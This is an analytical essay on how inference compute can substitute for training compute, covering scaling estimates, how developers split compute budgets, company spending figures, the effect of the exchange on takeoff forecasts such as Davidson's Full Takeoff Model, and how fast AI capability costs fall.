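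Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected combinations of techniques to save two to three OOMs, and no more than three to four even with new methods of a similar kind, except where answers are easy to check. The remaining savings also depend on how a model already divides its compute between training and inference. A heavily overtrained model that answers without much thinking already uses little inference compute, so its users can still gain a lot by adding more, while its developer would need a lot more training compute to reduce it further.

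### Small and large models side by side

These estimates come from curves fitted to one technique at a time. A more direct test is to give a small model extra inference compute and compare it with a larger model that has used the same total compute. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024) did this on mathematics problems, with a model about 14 times larger than the small one.

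The larger model answered once. The small model either revised its answers repeatedly or searched for solutions with the help of a trained scoring model. How much extra inference it could afford depended on how many questions the two models would face over their lives. If R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of pre-training tokens, and the larger model has M times as many parameters, both models use the same total compute when the small one multiplies its inference by

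M + 3(M − 1)/R.

The first M matches the compute that the larger model uses for each answer. The rest is the training compute saved by using the small model, divided among all its answers. For M = 14, the small model gets 258 times its normal inference compute if R is 0.16, 63 times if R is 0.79 and only 16 times if R is 22. The multiple is smaller for a heavily used model because the saved training compute is divided among more answers.

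Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty for the small model. Extra inference generally won on the easy and medium levels and where R was low. The larger model was usually better on the hardest questions or where R was high. When the small model almost never solves a question, revision and search have too few good attempts to build on, as the arithmetic of repeated sampling would suggest.

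The comparison slightly favoured inference in one respect: the larger model had 14 times the parameters but the same amount of training text, and a developer with that much compute would normally increase both. In other respects, the methods of 2024 held the small model back. Its revisions turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones unless a vote or a scoring model chose among them. Snell and colleagues also found that the best way to spend inference compute depended on a question's difficulty. Easy questions did best with a single line of revisions, and hard ones with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. By choosing the mixture for each difficulty level, they matched ordinary repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute needed to assess difficulty.

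More recently, Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and used published results to compare how many inference tokens the best models in each group needed to score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond. Those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million.

Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 OOMs of inference for one OOM of training, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson. But 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.16 OOMs. That ratio compares tokens, and a smaller model needs fewer operations per token. If both groups had the same ratio of training text to parameters, a tenfold difference in training compute would mean that the weaker models had about 3.2 times fewer parameters and used 4.6 times the inference compute, or 0.66 OOMs more. The multiple would be 1.4 if the training difference came entirely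 from model size, and 14.4 if it came entirely from the amount of text. So, measured in FLOP, one OOM of training could exchange for anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2 OOMs of inference.

The groups also contain models from different companies and years, and a recent model trained with little compute may benefit from better methods than an older one trained with more. Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. Training gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute as training gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token. It scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, though the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service conversations. On harder benchmarks, larger models tended to gain more from each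 extra token than smaller ones, which fits the results of Snell and colleagues. When a larger mixture-of-experts model needs so little extra compute per token, running the smaller one instead also saves little compute.

### Why the two budgets should be similar

A developer who can trade training compute for inference compute still has to decide how much of each to use. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI worked out which split reaches a given level of performance with the least total compute, and found that training and inference should usually get similar amounts.

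Let T be the training compute and I the inference compute over the model's whole life. Suppose that performance stays the same as long as T^x × I^y does, where x and y describe how much each kind of compute contributes. A small change keeps performance constant if x × (dT/T) + y × (dI/I) = 0. At the cheapest point, a small change also leaves the total T + I unchanged, so dI = −dT. Putting this into the first equation gives x/T = y/I, or

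T/I = x/y.

The budgets therefore split in the ratio x to y. If x and y are equal, one OOM of training replaces one OOM of inference, and the developer should divide its compute equally between them. Erdil's example is a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it used ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for inference, its total would fall from 101 units to 20.

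The result doesn't depend much on the exact exchange rate. At AlphaCode's rate of 1.5 OOMs of inference for one of training, 60% of the compute should go to training. Overtraining across its full span, which trades 1.2 OOMs of training for 0.7 of inference, gives 37%. One budget would be ten times the other only if one exponent were ten times the other, and none of the measured rates is close to that.

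The number of users doesn't affect how a developer should divide its compute between training and inference. A more popular model gives its developer a reason to train more, and the extra training reduces the inference compute needed per answer. With equal exponents, a hundredfold increase in the number of answers makes it best to use ten times the training compute and a tenth of the inference compute per answer. Both totals then rise tenfold and stay equal. Similarly, prices don't affect how the company should divide its money. If an operation costs half as much in inference as in training, the company should buy twice as many for inference.

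This works only while developers can still trade training compute for inference compute. Overtraining takes an extreme amount of extra training compute once a model has been shrunk four- or fivefold, so it can't provide the tenfold cut by itself. A company that has used up every way to save inference compute and still gains users must give inference a growing share of its compute. Erdil regards this as the most plausible way for the equal split to fail. He also mentions some smaller complications. Developers have to guess future demand before they train a model, chips get cheaper between training and use, and memory speed may limit inference more than training.

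If the curve bends, the rule uses the exchange rate at the developer's position on it. For overtraining, lifetime inference compute divided by training compute should equal the rate in the last column of the Chinchilla table. The half-size model, with a rate of 0.9, suits a developer who expects to use slightly less compute for inference than for training. The same formula gives a rate of about 2.7 for the 32-billion-parameter K2 model, which was trained on nearly 700 tokens per parameter. That size and amount of text would minimise total compute if the model eventually generated about 180 trillion tokens for users. The formula's constants come from older models trained on different text, so this is only a rough guide to what K2's developers may have expected.

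### What companies spend

Erdil started by observing that generating a year of answers took about as much compute as one training run. A hundred billion tokens a day is about 36 trillion a year. Leading models at the time were trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion. This comparison assumes that all the traffic went to a single model. Financial reports give a better view of how developers divide their compute, although they measure money instead of operations.

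For 2024, Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion, spread over several years, on research compute. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) draws on the company's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. A Chinese news report on the same accounts, *OpenAI财务数据* (Yang, 2026), says OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing, $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for serving customers. Epoch AI has compiled similar figures for Anthropic and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

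| Company and period | Research and training ($ billion) | Inference ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | 10.6 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 0.142 | 0.038 | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.183 | 0.009 | 20 |

Research and training cost the two largest companies about one and a half to two times as much as inference. This is roughly the ratio we would expect from the measured exchange rates, but the figures are uncertain. The Anthropic row combines press reports with projections made late in the year, and the payments to Microsoft may cover more than computing. Another estimate puts OpenAI's two budgets even closer together. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference from August to December 2025, when its revenue was $6 billion.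 At the same ratio, the full year's $13 billion of revenue would have required nearly $9 billion of inference. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

The Chinese companies fit the prediction less well. Both were spending on models while they still had few paying customers. Z.ai earned $27 million in revenue in the half-year and spent $183 million on research compute. Companies in that position are investing for future use, so a single year's accounts are weak evidence of how they would divide compute over a model's life.

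Fast growth distorts the figures for large companies too. Much of the compute that OpenAI paid for in 2024 went into models that people used in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion to $5 billion on research and training in 2024, and OpenAI paid Microsoft $6 billion for serving customers in 2025. When 2024 training is compared with 2025 inference, inference takes the larger share, but the two amounts are within a factor of two.

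A more serious difficulty is deciding what to count as training. In Erdil's calculation, T is the compute that goes into the model people use. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and only a minority to the final training of released models. If final runs took a tenth of $5 billion, inference cost more than three times as much, even before allowing for growth. Experiments improve models mostly by finding methods that move the whole curve and that later models can reuse, so it is hard to say how much of that spending belongs to any one model. The accounts show that neither side of the business is far larger than the other at the leading companies. They don't show that companies reached this balance by minimising total compute, since investors, competition and a chip shortage could produce similar numbers.

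Spending has grown quickly since, but the companies haven't published how they divide it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The research firm Sacra points out that this sum covers more than serving customers. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

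The split of spending between training and inference may also be diverging from the split of operations. Jason Li found in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the same chips are improving faster at inference than at training, inference will make up a growing share of the operations developers buy, even if they divide their spending the same way.

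### Why doubling the compute can quadruple the output

Erdil's calculation holds performance fixed and finds the lowest cost. A company that gets more chips can use the same tradeoff between training and inference to produce more. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* argues that the company's output should grow faster than its stock of chips.

With a given model, twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies, which do twice as much work. Output is therefore I × g(T), where g(T) is the amount of work the model does per unit of inference compute. Suppose that one more OOM of training saves c OOMs of inference for the same output. Then g(T) has to grow as T^c, and

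output ∝ I × T^c.

If c is 1, doubling both training and inference compute quadruples output, because twice as many copies can run and each needs half as much compute for the same work. At AlphaCode's rate, c is 1.5 and the same doubling raises output 5.7-fold. For overtraining, measured over its full range, c is about 0.6 and output triples.

This is because a company pays for training once, however many copies it runs. A firm that doubles its human workforce has to educate twice as many people, and educating each of them twice as well would double the cost again. An AI developer can spread the cost of better training over every copy. Human economies also have increasing returns, because one invention can help everyone, but AI systems would have that advantage in addition to the shared cost of training.

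The argument only requires that training and inference compute be exchangeable over a limited range. A developer who keeps the two in proportion never has to replace all of one with the other, and can still gain from doubling both. Eventually, the model does a task as well as anyone needs, or uses so little compute that there is nothing more to save. Producing a token of original text, for instance, takes at least about one FLOP. Doubling the chips then only doubles the output.

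Doubling the number of copies doubles the useful work only if the work can be divided among them, and many research problems cannot be divided this way. A company that quadruples its output may not quadruple its revenue, since customers may pay less per unit as supply grows.

Epoch AI uses an imaginary economy in which AI systems make computer chips to illustrate what increasing returns could lead to. Half of the chips train the AI and half run it, and c is 1. If K is the stock of chips and T is the training compute accumulated so far, then K grows at a rate of ½KT and T at a rate of ½K. Starting from K = T = 1, the exact solution is T = tan(t/4 + π/4) and K = (T² + 1)/2. The first doubling of the chip stock takes 1.05 units of time, the second 0.65 and the third 0.43, and the stock becomes infinite at t = π. This could not happen in a real economy, which has constraints that the model leaves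 out. Factories have to be built, energy and materials can run short, chips wear out, and training can improve only so much, and any one of these constraints would eventually slow the growth.

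## The exchange inside models of takeoff

To predict dates from increasing returns, a forecaster has to estimate the delays and limits that the imaginary chip economy leaves out. The Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of AI development and the world economy, does this and includes the exchange between training and inference compute. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses the model to estimate the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. The exchange has a large effect on the results, but the size of that effect depends on an assumption about how many copies of an AI system developers will be able to run, and current systems don't fit that assumption well.

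### How the Full Takeoff Model works

The model tracks the largest training run in the world. The effective compute of that run is the money spent on it, times the floating-point operations (FLOP) each dollar buys, times the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson measures efficiency relative to the algorithms of 2020, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute.

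In Davidson's model, each cognitive task has a training compute threshold. AI can do the task once the largest training run passes that threshold, and can automate it if there are also enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Davidson weights the tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude.

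The evidence for 4 OOMs is weak, as Davidson acknowledges. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about 5 OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest 1 or 2 OOMs. Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the unnamed reviewer argued that some of this evidence is irrelevant. The gap runs from the easiest tasks for AI to the hardest, so the rate at which AI improves at a single skill is weak evidence about it. Other evidence, such as the brain comparisons, gives only a minimum for the gap, and averaging several minimums gives too low an estimate. The reviewer therefore thought that, if the model's approach is right, takeoff could be slower than the model predicts.

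Davidson expects growing investment to raise effective compute by about half an OOM a year without any help from AI, so crossing the gap would take eight years. But AI speeds up the economy and research on chips and algorithms. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running more copies of the AI on its half raises output further, but Davidson's best guess is that output would reach only about eight times the original level, because the human half becomes a bottleneck. The extra output pays for larger training runs, and faster research makes each run more effective.

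With best-guess values for every parameter, crossing the gap takes about five years. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with values drawn from a range for each parameter. Among those that reached full automation by 2100, the median crossing time was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the equations, gives a median of 3.6 years, apparently from another version of the model.

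### How Davidson trades training for thinking time

Davidson's median estimate is that training a system to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. If the training run lasts four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, its chips perform 10²⁹ FLOP per second. After training, the same chips could run 10²⁹ / 10¹⁶ = 10¹³ copies, the 10 trillion that Davidson reports.

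Only tens of thousands of people work on the software of leading AI systems. Replacing them one for one would use a tiny part of the available compute, so developers could start earlier with a weaker system and run it for longer on each task. Davidson estimates that this might lower the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, possibly more. Including the exchange in the model moves Davidson's best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier.

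The rate is uncertain, and Davidson's examples imply different values. In one, 100 times the thinking time makes up for a training run ten times too small, so two OOMs of inference replace one of training. In another, a developer trains a system with 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 2 OOMs too little, and runs it on enough compute for 100 billion fully capable copies, but might get the output of only 1 billion. Here, two OOMs of inference replace two of training, so each OOM of training takes half as many OOMs of inference to replace as in the first example.

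The full version of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, describes the exchange as a use for surplus compute. If developers have more inference compute than they need to replace the people doing a task, the surplus can make up for a shortfall in training compute. Software research benefits most, because it employs so few people.

For example, the chips from a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP could run 100 billion copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each. Suppose a tenth of this compute replaces 30,000 AI researchers. That provides the compute of about 330,000 copies per researcher, a surplus of 5.5 OOMs. If two OOMs of inference make up for one of training, making up for the missing 2 OOMs of training takes only 4 OOMs of inference. If the compute for the other 90 billion copies has to replace 3 billion workers in the rest of the economy, the surplus there is 1.5 OOMs, which makes up for only about 0.7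 OOMs of training. AI could therefore take over AI research well before it could take over most other work.

### The reviewer's criticism and the published version

Davidson left the exchange switched off in the review draft. The reviewer rated this as one of the most serious problems, because the model's results were very sensitive to the exchange and developers would almost certainly use it. The reviewer wanted Davidson to switch it on "with reasonable settings".

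Davidson and the reviewer also disagreed about how far the exchange could go. Davidson had written that experiments supported it over a few orders of magnitude, while theory seemed to allow it almost without limit. The reviewer didn't think theory and experiment conflicted, and sent Davidson a mathematical model in which the exchange stops at about 3 orders of magnitude. That is near the top of the range Epoch AI later estimated for combined techniques, except on tasks with easily checked answers.

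The published version includes the exchange, though not in all its figures. The median date of full automation in Davidson's simulations is 2043, ten years earlier than the forecast in Bio Anchors, an earlier study by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the necessary training compute from comparisons with brains and evolution. Davidson names the exchange as one of the reasons for the difference. The cap on the exchange is seventh in Davidson's list of the parameters that matter most for takeoff speed. The exchange is on by default in the model's public playground, where anyone can change the parameters.

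The best-guess forecast of 2044 seems to leave out the exchange, since Davidson attributes that date to other causes and mentions the five-year shift separately. Including the exchange would give a date of about 2039. Readers comparing the model's forecasts therefore need to check whether each one includes the exchange.

The reviewer also thought that a new chain-of-thought method might bring AI to human level within a few years, and that the Full Takeoff Model couldn't represent such an advance. The development of reasoning models, which first appeared after the review, supports this doubt about the model. The model treats better algorithms as a multiplier on training compute, which captures only part of how reasoning models improved. Their training also lengthened the span of the exchange, and the model treats the cap on that span as fixed.

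### Earlier arrival and shorter takeoff are different effects

If inference can replace some training, full automation arrives sooner. Whether takeoff also becomes shorter depends on how much training the exchange saves at the beginning of the gap and how much at the end.

Suppose that effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, and that without the exchange AI can do 20% of tasks in year 10 and all of them in year 18. Then each OOM of training compute that the exchange saves brings a milestone two years closer.

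| Training saved at 20% of tasks | Training saved at 100% of tasks | AI can do 20% | AI can do 100% | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Year 10 | Year 18 | 8 years |
| 2 OOMs | 2 OOMs | Year 6 | Year 14 | 8 years |
| None | 2 OOMs | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 years |
| 2 OOMs | 1 OOM | Year 6 | Year 16 | 10 years |

An equal saving at the start and end of takeoff makes the whole takeoff happen earlier without shortening it. Takeoff is shorter if the saving is larger at the end and longer if it is larger at the start, though even then full automation comes sooner than it would have without the exchange.

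The exchange could make takeoff shorter or longer. The stock of chips grows during takeoff, so developers have more surplus inference compute at the end, which favours a shorter takeoff. But if the early tasks are mostly ones with easily checked answers, such as programming, they also have the widest spans, so the saving is larger at the beginning, which favours a longer takeoff.

The full model includes effects that the table leaves out. It assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can automate about 6% of tasks, after which investment grows much faster. An exchange that helps with the earliest tasks makes this happen sooner. If surplus compute lets AI take over AI research early, as in the example with 30,000 researchers, effective compute also grows faster for the rest of the takeoff.

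Davidson's simulations suggest that the training requirement affects the date of full automation much more than the length of takeoff. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033, while the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years. Davidson lowered the requirement directly instead of adding inference compute, but trading training compute for inference compute also lowers it.

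Takeoff is shorter partly because developers can scale up faster. If AI is easy to train, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins. Developers can then cross much of the gap by raising that share, which Davidson expects to grow about threefold a year once investors recognize AI's potential. If AI is hard to train, they will have used up that option before takeoff begins.

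### How many copies developers could run

Davidson's argument finds a surplus of inference compute because it assumes a very high training requirement. If running a copy always takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and training always takes four months, a lower training requirement proportionally reduces the number of copies that the training chips can run.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Copies the same chips could run |
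|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10 trillion |
| 10³⁴ | 100 billion |
| 10³² | 1 billion |
| 10²⁸ | 100,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 1,000 |

Davidson notes that if capable AI takes less than about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, there may not be enough copies of it to speed up research much. So in the forecasts where capable AI comes soonest, developers also have the least spare inference compute to use in place of training.

Current models allow an estimate that doesn't depend on the figure of 10¹⁶. The 2N and 6ND rules imply that the compute used to train a model on D tokens is enough to run it on about 3D tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 45 trillion. A person who thinks at one token a second for 2,000 hours a year processes 7.2 million tokens in that time, so 45 trillion tokens correspond to about 6 million human work-years.

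Davidson's 10 trillion copies, running day and night for four months, would do about 14 trillion work-years. That is more than two million times (over 6 OOMs) what the 3D rule gives for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. For the rule to give a number that large, the model would have to train on about 3 × 10¹⁹ tokens.

Davidson's requirement is so high partly because the Bio Anchors estimates allow for very long training tasks. If a system has to run for months before it gets feedback, each piece of training data takes months of computation. This greatly increases the compute needed to train the system but not the compute needed to run it, so the training compute could run a huge surplus of copies. If developers can train capable systems on shorter tasks, the requirement falls and most of the surplus disappears.

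When a better method reduces the compute needed for training, the number of copies the training chips can then run depends on whether the method saves training text or parameters. If a model of the same size needs a tenth as much text, training takes a tenth of the chips, and those chips can run only a tenth as many copies. If the model needs a tenth as many parameters and the same amount of text, training also takes a tenth of the chips, but each token takes a tenth of the compute to process, so the number of copies stays the same. If developers cut parameters and text tenfold each, training compute falls a hundredfold and the number of copies falls tenfold.

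The training runs behind leading models are much smaller than Davidson's thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates had usually been too high and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

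Davidson's thresholds assume 2020 algorithms, so they aren't directly comparable with Kaplan's figure. If algorithms had become twice as efficient every year since 2020, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would be equivalent to 6 × 10²⁷ with 2020 algorithms. Even a sixfold gain every year would raise that only to about 5 × 10³⁰, still below the 10³² that Davidson's best guess requires for 20% of tasks. But the number of copies developers can run depends on how many physical chips they have. If a more efficient algorithm lets them train the model on fewer chips, those chips can run fewer copies after training, unless the algorithm also reduces the compute each copy needs.

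If a second of human thought takes 10¹⁶ FLOP, the compute from a training run of 10²⁶ operations would supply only about 1,400 work-years. The 3D rule gives 6 million if the model trained on 15 trillion tokens. This estimate is larger because it counts each token as a second of thought. Such a model would have about 1.1 trillion active parameters and use about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, far less than 10¹⁶. The larger estimate is right only if one of the model's tokens is equivalent to a second of human thought.

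Hard tasks may already use most of the compute that Davidson's argument counts as surplus. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the best models reached a 14-hour horizon with a limit of 50 million tokens per task. If every task used that many, 45 trillion tokens would cover 900,000 tasks of that length, or about 6,300 work-years. Done in four months, that work would equal the output of about 20,000 full-time people, close to the number who work on leading AI software. The real figure is higher because many runs end before the limit.

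On easier tasks, the chips used for one training run could run more than enough AI for AI research, but not enough for the whole economy. If one token replaces one second of human thought, those chips could do the work of about 20 million full-time people. That is hundreds of times the number of AI researchers, but less than 1% of the world's 3 billion workers. A company has more chips than one training run uses, but even ten times as many would replace only 200 million people. In the Full Takeoff Model, a shortage of chips to run AI rarely delays automation. With today's ratio of training to inference compute, however, that shortage could become the main limit on automation outside research.

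Lukas Finnveden, who gave Davidson feedback on the study, used the same arithmetic in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) to argue more generally that AI systems will do a great deal of mediocre or specialised work before any of them is broadly better than human experts. Training a model takes so much more compute than running it that developers can run a very large number of copies as soon as training ends. The argument holds with far fewer than 10 trillion copies. Even the work of 20 million people would matter greatly if a company directed it at a few problems, although it would matter less if each copy needed thousands of tokens to match a second of an expert's thought.

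### Whether more copies can replace longer thought

Davidson's example gives one system 100 times the thinking time, but the surplus compute is capacity to run more copies at once. Under a deadline, the surplus helps only if the system thinks much faster than a person or many copies can share the work.

In most of the evidence Davidson cites, the extra compute went largely into producing many candidate answers or moves and choosing among them. The examples are AlphaCode and Codex, which write programs, WebGPT, which answers questions with the help of web searches, and Jones's experiments with the game Hex. Applying the same exchange to every cognitive task is a large extrapolation, because full automation would also have to cover management, negotiation and the choice of research directions, where a bad answer may look good for months.

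The later success of reasoning models supports the idea that inference compute can substitute for training compute when fast systems have hours or days to work, but it doesn't show that a billion copies working for an hour can replace one copy working for a century.

Copies can also divide a project among themselves, but the parallelisation penalty in Davidson's model reduces the gain. If research output grows with the square root of the number of copies, 100 times as many copies produce only ten times the output. An exchange that needs two OOMs of extra thinking would then need four OOMs of extra copies.

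The same penalty makes a shortage of copies less serious. If there are two million times fewer copies than Davidson assumed, research output under the square-root rule is only about 1,500 times lower.

In AI research, copies of an AI also compete with experiments for chips. The Full Takeoff Model accounts for this by treating experiment compute as a separate input to software research, one that more thinking can't replace. A company that used all its spare chips for thinking would leave its researchers, human or AI, with none for testing their ideas.

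### Inference in later models

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) is a later economic model in the same tradition as Davidson's. Training compute determines which tasks AI can automate, and inference compute determines how many AI workers can do them. Society divides one stock of compute between the two, so training a better system leaves fewer chips to run the existing one. This division balances the quality of AI workers against their number, whereas in Davidson's model a large enough number can also make up for missing quality.

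The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, begins with a milestone called the superhuman coder. A company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The forecast then estimates how long people alone would take to reach each later milestone and divides that time by how much AI speeds up research.

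This definition includes a limit on inference compute. A company with 1,000 engineers might have ten times as many chips as it needs to train a model on 15 trillion tokens in four months. If all its chips served that model, they could produce about 45 million tokens a second. Five percent of that, divided among 30,000 agents (30 for each engineer), is 75 tokens a second per agent. An agent that works 30 times as fast as an engineer could therefore use only 2.5 tokens for each second of the engineer's work. A system that could do all the coding but needed 1,000 tokens for each second of an engineer's work would not meet the definition. The milestone therefore comes later than the first system that can do the work with unlimited compute.

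The AI Futures Model, which the same group released in December 2025, starts with how METR's time horizons have grown with effective compute. It extends that trend to the time horizon at which AI could do all of an AI company's coding, which gives the effective compute needed for that milestone, called the Automated Coder. The model then uses this figure to estimate what fraction of coding AI can automate with less effective compute.

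Some of the exchange enters these models through the measured horizons, which depend on how many tokens the tests allow. In AISI's tests, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon sevenfold. If horizons double every five months, that equals about 14 months of progress. A forecaster who starts from tests with small budgets could therefore place the milestone more than a year too late for a company willing to use more inference compute. If test budgets have also risen over time, some of the gain attributed to growth in effective compute came from inference, and the trend will continue at the same pace only if budgets keep rising too.

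## When capabilities arrive and how suddenly

Tests with small inference budgets can miss a capability because a model may already be able to do a task, but only with more compute than the test allows. Such a capability arrives early but is expensive, and more people can use it as the price falls. This makes progress more gradual than it would be if every advance required a larger training run. But relying on inference compute can also make progress more sudden, if someone finds a new way to use it that works on existing models and chips.

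### How much earlier a capability appears

Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that one order of magnitude (OOM) more inference compute improves performance as much as 0.7 OOMs more pre-training compute. By this rule, a model using 100 times its normal inference compute would perform like one with about 25 times as much pre-training compute (1.4 OOMs).

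*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute for pre-training language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, a 25-fold increase takes two years. A developer willing to use 100 times as much compute per answer would therefore get a capability about two years earlier than through larger training runs alone. Each tenfold increase in inference compute brings the capability forward by about a year.

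The lead would be longer if pre-training compute now grows more slowly, as Ord believes. Better algorithms shorten the lead, because they let developers reach the same level sooner without the extra inference. There is no lead for tasks outside the span.

### How long it stays expensive

Suppose that a capability first costs M times what a buyer can afford, and that its cost falls r-fold a year. After t years, the cost has fallen by a factor of r^t. The buyer can afford it when r^t = M, so the delay in years is

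t = ln M / ln r.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated r from the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that is 100 times too expensive becomes affordable in 1.8 years, and one that is 1,000 times too expensive in 2.7 years.

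How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the task and on how long ago a model first reached that score. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on games. Just after a model first reached a score, the cost of matching it fell at a rate of about 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate was 4.7-fold a year.

Other studies measure the quality-adjusted prices of models on the market and find slower falls. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a fall of about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. The September 2026 version of Zhu's price index in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) implies a fall of only about 2.1-fold a year.

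| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Delay if 10 times too expensive | Delay if 100 times too expensive | Delay if 1,000 times too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, score just reached | 75-fold | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
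| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.3-fold | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 5.7 years |
| Zhu | 2.1-fold | 3.2 years | 6.3 years | 9.5 years |

The first and third rows hold only if a temporary rate lasts. If the rate instead slows evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years and then stays there, a tenfold fall takes seven months, a 100-fold fall 1.4 years and a 1,000-fold fall 2.7 years. A 10,000-fold fall takes 4.2 years, compared with 3.6 years at a constant 13-fold a year. The simple formula therefore overstates short delays and understates very long ones.

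The studies disagree partly because they measure different prices. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that matches an old score, so their rates apply to a buyer with a fixed task who is willing to switch models. Prices rarely fall that fast for customers who stay with one model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that the price of a given model fell by only about 14% a year on average, and that most of the improvement came from new models with more capability per dollar. Zhu found no fall in the price of a completed task, because reasoning models used more tokens as the price of each token fell.

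The estimated price change also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimated yearly change moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimated yearly price changes of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold for two mathematics tests. Retries and human checking also add to the cost of real work, and they may not get cheaper as fast as the model does.

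### Checking the formula against two benchmarks

In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Roodman and Bye report that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score less than 18 months later for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the formula predicts that this drop would take 2.6 years. The cost actually fell about 80-fold a year, slightly faster than their estimate for a score that a model has only just reached. GPQA is a favourable case, though, because its questions are short and multiple-choice.

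ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, shows how hard it can be to determine M. In December 2024, OpenAI had a preview of o3 tested on the puzzles with two amounts of inference compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 75.7% with the smaller amount and 87.5% with the larger. According to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, the smaller test used six samples per puzzle, and the larger used 1,024 and took 172 times as much compute. At 13-fold a year, a buyer who could afford only the smaller amount would have had to wait two years for the extra 12 percentage points.

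But nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what the larger test cost. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the organisers first put it at around $3,000 per puzzle and later at perhaps $30,000. For a buyer willing to pay $3 per puzzle, M is 1,000 under the first estimate and 10,000 under the second. The tenfold revision adds about 11 months to the predicted delay, so even a large error in the starting cost matters less than the choice of r.

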